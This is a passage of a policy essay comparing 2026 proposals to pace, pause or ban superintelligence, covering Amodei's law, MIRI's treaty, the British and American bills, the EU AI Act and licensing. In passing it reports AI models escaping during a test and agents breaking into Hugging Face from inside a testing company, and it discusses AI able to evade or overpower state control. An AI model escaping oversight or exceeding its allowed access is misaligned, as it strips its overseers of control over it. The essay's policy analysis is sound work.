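By December, people who shared a fear of superintelligence were proposing different remedies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law to slow companies down. The AI Futures Project wanted an immediate pause while the United States negotiated with China. MIRI's researchers had drafted a treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues describe in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill for a permanent ban.

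| Proposal | What stops | What allows it to restart | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's law | Models that become more capable without becoming safer to match; for 60 to 90 days, the use of a much stronger model to build its successor | Better safeguards, or the end of the wait | Pacing |
| AI Futures Project's plan | AI research and development, as soon as possible | A deal with China for slow development, or China's refusal to make one | Pause, then pacing |
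| MIRI's treaty | Training above a set amount of computation, and research that leads towards superintelligence | A solution to the main problems of alignment, perhaps decades later | Conditional ban |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence, and for now other advanced AI | Nothing for superintelligence; federal rules for the rest | Permanent ban, with a pause |

Pacing slows the development of advanced AI but doesn't change where it leads. Sanders compared the race to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator isn't enough and the driver has to brake. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) used the same comparison to criticise one popular form of pacing, in which a company must convince auditors that each model is safe before using it. Westover argued that even a driver who can see the edge shouldn't wait until the last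 moment to brake, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. Westover also argued that nobody knows how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors under pressure would end up approving dangerous models.

Gebru and Torres had reached nearly the same conclusion in 2024. They started from a system's purpose and Westover from its power, but both doubted that an auditor could have good enough grounds to approve one. Westover's doubt is about what people know now, so it supports waiting, whereas Gebru and Torres object to building such systems at all.

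Amodei's waiting period could slow the acceleration of AI progress without stopping it. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build its next model, and each model helps it build the following one in half the time. It would finish five models in about 233 days, the last in little more than a week. If each model had to wait 60 days before helping with the next, and no work went on in the meantime, five models would take about 473 days, and the gap between models would shrink only to about 68 days. Older models could keep working during the wait, though, so it would probably slow progress less than this. The Common Dreams article *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who complained that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. In this example progress still accelerates, but far less than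 it would without the wait.

The cliff comparison assumes that building advanced AI will end in disaster, which is what the two sides dispute. Amodei thinks people can make the risks "very small" if they make the right choices. The comparison also counts against every kind of restraint except a permanent ban, because the other three, including pacing, would still allow advanced AI to be built eventually. The AI Futures Project wants development to resume slowly, and has published a plan for delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. MIRI would lift its ban one day.

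Some safety advocates doubt that anyone has described a future with superintelligence that is worth pursuing. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz argues that AI companies' plans tend to end with AI in charge, whether or not their leaders want that. Several of those leaders reject that outcome, and Jan Leike, the safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, disavowed it. Mowshowitz replies that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. His objection applies even if alignment succeeds, so it is close to the ethicists' worry about self-government.

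**A ban can't work, or would give up too much.** In his second essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

These are separate objections. If Amodei's only objection were that a ban can't be enforced, a way to enforce it would answer him. Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if everyone joined. He also notes that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong.

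The two sides agree more about enforcement than they appear to. Scher and colleagues accept that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They think an agreement between the two countries could work, because training the most advanced models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and monitor. They admit that better algorithms could undermine the agreement by making smaller training runs more dangerous, and that governments lack the political will. Ball fears that enforcement would require a global organisation with almost unlimited power. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement carries some risk of authoritarian rule, but think the race carries more.

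Amodei's figures make cooperation with China important to pacing too. He hopes for an extra year or two, but says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. American companies would therefore lose their lead by taking that long, unless China also slowed down. Amodei would try to slow China by restricting its access to advanced chips, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Lifland and his colleagues think alignment will take many years, so they consider an agreement with China almost unavoidable. Pacing might be enough if Amodei is right about how much time safety research needs, but if Lifland and his colleagues are right, it would use up the American lead without solving alignment.

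The benefits matter to Amodei personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A ban could mean that many other people also die before a cure arrives, which is a serious argument against an unnecessary ban. But any delay has this drawback, including the one Amodei chose in November, so he can't think it always outweighs safety. MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing AI, which reduces the loss, though Scher and colleagues accept that some benefits would have to wait.

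### What AI ethicists said in 2026

While safety researchers argued about how much to slow AI development, many ethicists continued to ask who controlled it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) replied to Amodei's first essay five days after it appeared. Karpf is a critic of the technology industry rather than an AI ethicist, but he made the same argument that ethicists had made against the 2023 letter. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made harm more likely and that nothing about the future of AI was inevitable. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf didn't think the industry should regulate itself.

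Amodei accepts part of this. He wants binding laws and evaluators from outside the companies. But under his first step, companies still choose how much the evaluators may see, and Anthropic withheld the data that readers of METR's report most needed. Karpf's objection doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is possible, and it also applies to a pause if the companies decide when to end it.

Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions published that September, describes AI ethicists much as reporters had in 2023. It names Gebru as a notable voice but includes no response from her to Coxon, Amodei or that summer's incidents. She isn't known to have endorsed any of that year's proposals for restraint or changed her mind about AGI.

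Torres, one of the safety community's fiercest critics, had already called for a permanent ban in 2025. Mother Jones reported in November that some observers who had doubted warnings of an AI takeover had partly changed their minds, but it didn't describe this as a movement among ethicists. No leading AI ethicist is known to have publicly changed position in 2026 on whether anyone should build superintelligence.

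The ethicists' concerns may still have helped the safety community. More than 100 million people saw Coxon's posts, compared with about 6 million who saw a very similar resignation message from Leike in 2024. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, suggests that anger about data centres had made people more receptive. In a survey shortly before Coxon resigned, 64% of respondents said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills. The evidence is mostly timing, and the hacking incidents that summer must also have made people more receptive. But if Lichtenberg is right, concern about a present harm drew attention to extinction, the opposite of what the distraction argument implies.

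## What the disagreement has meant for law and policy

People who disagree about the goal of AI tend to want different laws. Ethicists usually ask for rights and accountability. If a bank's program denies someone a loan, they want that person to be able to find out why and the bank to answer for any discrimination. Safety researchers who want to build advanced AI carefully ask companies to test their most capable models and hold back any that fail. People who think nobody should build a superintelligence want it banned.

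Lawmakers also have to decide when each rule applies. The rule about loans depends on how the bank uses its program, however simple the program is. A testing rule depends on how capable a model is, or on how much computation its developer used to train it, which is easier to measure. A prohibition is harder to write, because its wording must allow a court to recognise something that doesn't exist yet.

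### Two kinds of rule in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 combines rules about how AI is used with rules about capable models. The European Commission's first draft, proposed in April 2021 before ChatGPT existed, was almost entirely about uses. The Act bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets strict conditions for others, including hiring, lending and border control. A company that sells a program for choosing job applicants must check its data for bias, document how the program works and make sure a person can overrule it.

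The rules on general models came later. Companies that sell such models in Europe must publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes the model poses a "systemic risk". Its provider must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents.

Digital rights groups fought mainly over how AI is used. In 2021 more than a hundred of them called for a full ban on face recognition in public places and on software that predicts who will commit crimes. They got only part of this, since police may still use live face recognition for certain purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim. Governments wanted to keep that power, and there is little sign that the groups lost the argument because of talk of extinction.

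On general models, the split affected people's reasons more than the outcome, because the two communities wanted much the same thing. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied since 2021 for the EU's AI Act to cover these models. In April 2023, two weeks after ethicists had attacked the institute's pause letter, the AI Now Institute, Gebru and dozens of others also asked the EU to regulate them. They argued that developers shouldn't be able to escape responsibility by adding a disclaimer. The main resistance came from companies and from France, Germany and Italy, which in November 2023 proposed that developers of such models regulate themselves.

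The Act doesn't settle whether anyone should build AGI, and a company that meets its legal duties may train larger models. The Act also exempts much research and testing before a product goes on sale, although OpenAI's models escaped during a test. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the rules on high-risk uses by up to 16 months because technical standards weren't ready. It left the duties for the most capable models in place.

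### Bletchley, California and a change of name

Britain's AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was the first big diplomatic event about advanced AI. Just before it opened, more than a hundred organisations and experts, including the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, called it a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to the prime minister. They complained that the government had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI and had concentrated on speculative dangers. US Vice-President Kamala Harris made a similar point in London that week, asking whether it wasn't existential for an old man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

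The letter didn't change the agenda at Bletchley, though the declaration signed there by 28 countries and the EU mentioned bias and privacy. The Paris summit, fifteen months later, gave much more time to jobs, public benefit and investment, and this time it was Amodei who called the summit a missed opportunity. The split therefore affected what ministers discussed, but neither summit produced binding rules. The most lasting result of Bletchley was an institute that the British government set up to test advanced models.

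California came closer to passing a binding law. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and they could have been sued over certain disasters. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress.

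AI ethicists were less prominent on either side. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that year that safety isn't a property of a model, because the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. This is an argument against any law that regulates models by size. But the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, which usually campaign on present harms, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill.

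Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models because they were large and expensive, whether or not anyone used them for important decisions or with sensitive data. An ethicist could have made the same objection, and Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that month, many of them about present harms such as deepfakes. The objection gave him a respectable reason for the veto, but he probably had others. The state's largest companies had lobbied hard for it, so ethicists shouldn't be given the credit. A year later Newsom signed a weaker law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

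In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. No government in the other cases chose so openly between the two communities' subjects. The institute's work changed less than its name did, because it had always spent most of its effort on advanced models, and it kept studying how they might escape control.

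Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after it and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Vice-President J. D. Vance had told the summit that worrying about safety wouldn't win the future, and the new American administration preferred the word "security". The split between AI ethics and AI safety doesn't explain this timing, but it may have made bias easier to drop, since the institute could stop working on it and still satisfy most safety researchers.

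### The British bill

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a ban, had written the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage national security because of its ability to overpower, evade or subvert the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. This gives a court a more definite test than "far exceeds people in nearly every cognitive task". But because the definition doesn't mention how intelligent the system is, it might cover a program that can do nothing except hack very well, and it would exclude a machine that outthought everyone but couldn't threaten the state.

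An earlier amendment that Sobel backed, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covered only systems that could compromise national security autonomously and escape human oversight. The draft bill's definition has no such limit, so a machine that obeyed its owner perfectly would still be illegal if the owner could use it to defeat the police. The ban also binds the Crown, so the government couldn't build such a machine either. The draft therefore partly addresses the ethicists' worry about concentrated power, whether or not that was intended.

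The draft makes it a crime to develop a superintelligence deliberately, or recklessly to risk doing so. It also restricts three things that ControlAI calls precursors:

- computing power, whose main suppliers would have to keep a register of their customers;
- dangerous skills, such as hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing weapons, which companies would have to take precautions against improving;
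- automated AI research, which would be a crime in itself if an AI chose the methods and no person had approved them at each important stage.

Under the draft, a company couldn't defend deliberately developing a superintelligence by showing that it meant to do good or had followed an industry safety code. When a court decided whether a company had been reckless, extra precautions would help the company only if they were meant to prevent a superintelligence, not to control one, so years of successful alignment research would be no excuse. The draft also sets no condition for lifting the ban, so the ban would be permanent unless Parliament repealed it.

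Inspectors could enter a company's premises, test its models and forbid the company to watch the tests or keep the results, which would make it harder to train the next model to pass. The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop work for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no rule. On conviction, courts would confiscate the models and normally have them destroyed.

The ban would apply only where a substantial part of the work took place in Britain. It could still cover work by Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but Google could move that work abroad. The draft would therefore also require ministers to seek a worldwide ban and to host or co-host a ministerial meeting about it every six months.

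On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government had declined to support it but was considering narrower measures against threats to national security. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills seldom become law, even when ministers don't object, because Parliament gives them little time. Sobel's bill isn't known to have advanced since.

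It may still put pressure on ministers to keep a more modest promise. Labour had won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the handful of companies with the most powerful models. More than a year later, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the government hadn't introduced a bill. By the autumn of 2026, Sobel belonged to a group of over 125 parliamentarians who wanted such rules, and he hoped Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to start international talks.

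### The American bill

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September, after narrowing its definition of superintelligence. The definition in the first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sanders's office, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. That is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and some people would say that companies have already built it. The version they introduced covers AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, according to the press release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any AI able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

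The sponsors presented part of the bill as a way to hold companies to their promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind, and says none of them has taken meaningful steps to back those promises up. The promises came from policies of testing for particular dangers, which companies had offered as an alternative to stricter law.

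Besides the permanent ban, the bill would temporarily pause systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The EU presumes a systemic risk at the same threshold but requires extra tests rather than a halt. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before release, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains.

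The most disputed part of the bill concerns "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the text, which forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Two of these are the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers. The sponsors said in their press release that current models can do both. Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' existing systems.

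That reading seems right, and it means that the precursor clause would at first have a much larger effect than the ban in the bill's title. A supporter might welcome this, since a ban that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late. But then the sponsors should say so, and Casar's assurance that the bill wouldn't pause all AI is less comforting than it sounds. Reason also complains that the bill would punish people for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done. The law already does this with explosives, though explosives are much easier to identify than a system's capacity to "greatly accelerate" research.

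| | Sobel's bill, as ControlAI drafted it | Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as superintelligence | AI that could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the state | AI that exceeds people in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| What else it forbids | Automated AI research, and failing to take precautions against dangerous skills | Systems with a precursor trait and, for now, development of advanced AI |
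| Who enforces it | The Home Secretary, through inspectors and emergency orders | A new federal department, through charters and approvals |
| Heaviest penalty for a person | Life in prison | 20 years in prison |
| Heaviest penalty for a company | The greater of £18 million and 10% of worldwide turnover, plus daily fines and loss of its models | Loss of its right to operate, and of related assets |
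| Last known position | Introduced, without government support | In committee |

The American bill was still in committee in early November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Casar told an interviewer in November that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, would be an important priority for the next Congress and might win some Republican votes. Reason points out that the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

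### Sanders and Bannon

Casar's hope of Republican votes has some basis. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Sanders attended a conference on AI in September 2026 alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon. Bannon had signed the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition. Sanders and Bannon both distrust the owners of the large technology companies and think they shouldn't decide everyone else's future.

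Sanders and Bannon agree much less about enforcing a ban. Sanders wants a new cabinet department, while Bannon became famous for promising the "deconstruction of the administrative state". In June, Sanders also proposed a one-time tax on the largest AI companies' stock to pay for a public wealth fund. He wants Trump to negotiate with Xi Jinping as Ronald Reagan did with Mikhail Gorbachev, but Bannon has long treated the Chinese Communist Party as an enemy to defeat. Their reasons differ too. Sanders talks mostly about oligarchs, workers and democracy, while Bannon often attacks transhumanism. Torres also attacks transhumanism, but would agree with Bannon about little else.

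The alliance is therefore good at opposing things. It can help block a law that companies want, or make a ban respectable to both parties in Congress, but it would come under strain as soon as someone had to staff a regulator or sign a treaty with China.

Some bills suggest how politicians might combine the two communities' concerns without such an alliance. A bill that Sanders introduced in March (U.S. Senate, 2026) would ban the building of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect people from AI. That law would have to protect privacy, civil rights and working families as well as the future of humanity. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), an earlier and milder bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley, would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI. It lists risks to civil liberties and labour markets as well as to national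 security and public safety.

The one-page summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act doesn't mention discrimination, surveillance or working conditions. An AI ethicist could support the ban, but would need other laws to address most of the problems AI ethicists study.

### The race with China

The White House's main objection to all this is that the United States would lose to China. Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever won superintelligence would win outright. In the same speech he said that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. He had just announced that the government would use the word "superintelligence" for all AI, so the remark shows that he opposes restraining AI in general, but not that he has considered whether anyone should build a machine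 far more intelligent than people.

Trump's administration prefers existing institutions and voluntary agreements. In June he signed an order under which developers may share new models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In early September all G20 members endorsed principles that recommend applying each sector's existing rules to AI instead of creating AI-specific regulators, Forkast reports. Gebru has also asked existing agencies to do more, but she wants them to use their powers against AI companies, while the administration mainly wants to avoid new obstacles.

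Accelerationists and the White House have a reasonable case if whoever builds a superintelligence can control it, because a country that stopped alone would give a rival an enormous advantage. The American bill is open to this objection because its pause would start at once, before any agreement with China. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose it for that reason. But if nobody can control a superintelligence, building one first would bring no advantage, as Grace warned in 2023. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, therefore proposes starting with agreements between pairs of countries, backed by deterrence and by Western control over the supply of advanced chips.

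Some people who fear superintelligence think a ban goes too far for now. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi. Like Miotti, he expects safety to depend on China, but he didn't endorse an American ban as a first step.

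### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor object to prohibition for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025, they argue that AI will change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as gradually. A new method may take months to invent, but people take years to turn it into useful products, and organisations take longer still to change how they work. Factories didn't gain much from electric motors until their owners had rearranged the buildings around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adapt to AI just as slowly, which would give people decades to adjust and keep control.

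They therefore prefer resilience to what they call nonproliferation, meaning attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading or from existing at all. Resilience means making society better able to withstand misuse and accidents. If AI helps criminals find flaws in software, governments should help defenders find and fix them first. If AI helps someone design a virus, better monitoring for outbreaks is useful, and it would also catch a natural one. These measures work even if a forbidden model leaks, while a ban that fails once may leave people with no protection.

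They also argue that prohibition could do harm even if it succeeded. Enforcing it would concentrate power in the few companies and governments allowed to handle advanced AI. If everyone relied on those few, a single failure could affect everybody. This worry is similar to the one ethicists have about the industry, and it is a good reason to ask who would oversee the regulator.

The weak point in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is the slow timetable. It describes how banks and hospitals adopt AI, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so from inside the company that was testing them, without any such adoption. A company can also put AI to work on its own research much faster than the rest of the economy can reorganise. They could answer that such incidents call for better computer security rather than a ban, and for the incidents of 2026 that may be enough. Better security would not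 be enough against a machine that could defeat it, but they doubt that people will have to face one soon.

A government could pursue both resilience and prohibition, strengthening its defences and banning superintelligence. The two views conflict mainly over what to do while nobody knows which is right. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI is a normal technology. An advocate of a ban would answer that too little restraint could be fatal if AI is not a normal technology.

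### One licence for two communities

Licensing is a good test of whether one law could serve people who disagree about the goal. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. Many safety researchers liked the idea, but Narayanan and Kapoor answered that licences would be hard to enforce and would protect large companies from small competitors.

The charter in Sanders and Casar's bill is a licence of this kind. A company would have to describe its plans, and the department would refuse permission unless it was satisfied. Ethicists should like the charter because it puts the burden of proof on the company, as the testing argument requires, and takes the decision away from executives. Safety researchers should like it too, because the department could intervene before training begins.

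But whether the charter applies depends on how much computation was used to train a model, and many programs that ethicists worry about need very little. A hiring program trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations could discriminate against thousands of people. A law that addressed both communities' concerns would therefore have to require a licence whenever a use is risky or a model is powerful. The EU's AI Act already has separate rules for roughly these two cases, though it mostly imposes duties instead of requiring a licence.

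The table shows how three people might judge applications under such a law.

| Application | Ethicist who rejects AGI as a goal | Researcher who wants to build AGI safely | Advocate of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that ranks job applicants | Approve only after checks for bias | Accept the ethicist's checks | Accept the ethicist's checks |
| A larger general model that passed every danger test | Refuse unless the company limits it to uses it has tested | Approve | Refuse if it could speed up AI research |
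| A superintelligence with strong evidence of alignment | Refuse | Approve | Refuse, unless the ban is conditional and its conditions have been met |

All three could vote for this law without first agreeing about the last two rows, because they would be leaving that argument to the regulator. If the law required proof that a general system was safe in every use, nobody could meet the standard, and the licence would become a ban. If passing a list of tests were enough, it would become permission to build AGI. The wording of the standard of proof and the choice of who sits on the licensing board would therefore decide the question that the legislators had avoided.

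Legislators could avoid some of this by licensing AI up to a stated limit and prohibiting anything beyond it, as Sanders and Casar propose. That would keep a lenient regulator from weakening the ban. But it would lose the support of researchers who want to build a safe superintelligence, and ethicists and advocates of a ban would have to argue about how low the limit should be.

An ethicist who rejects AGI and an advocate who fears that AI will soon automate its own development would both want the limit well below superintelligence. They could agree on a number even if the ethicist thought the systems above it were too general to test and the advocate thought they were too capable to control. That agreement might break down if a company offered a very powerful system with one narrow, well-tested purpose, such as designing better AI, because the advocate's objection would apply to it but the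 ethicist's might not.
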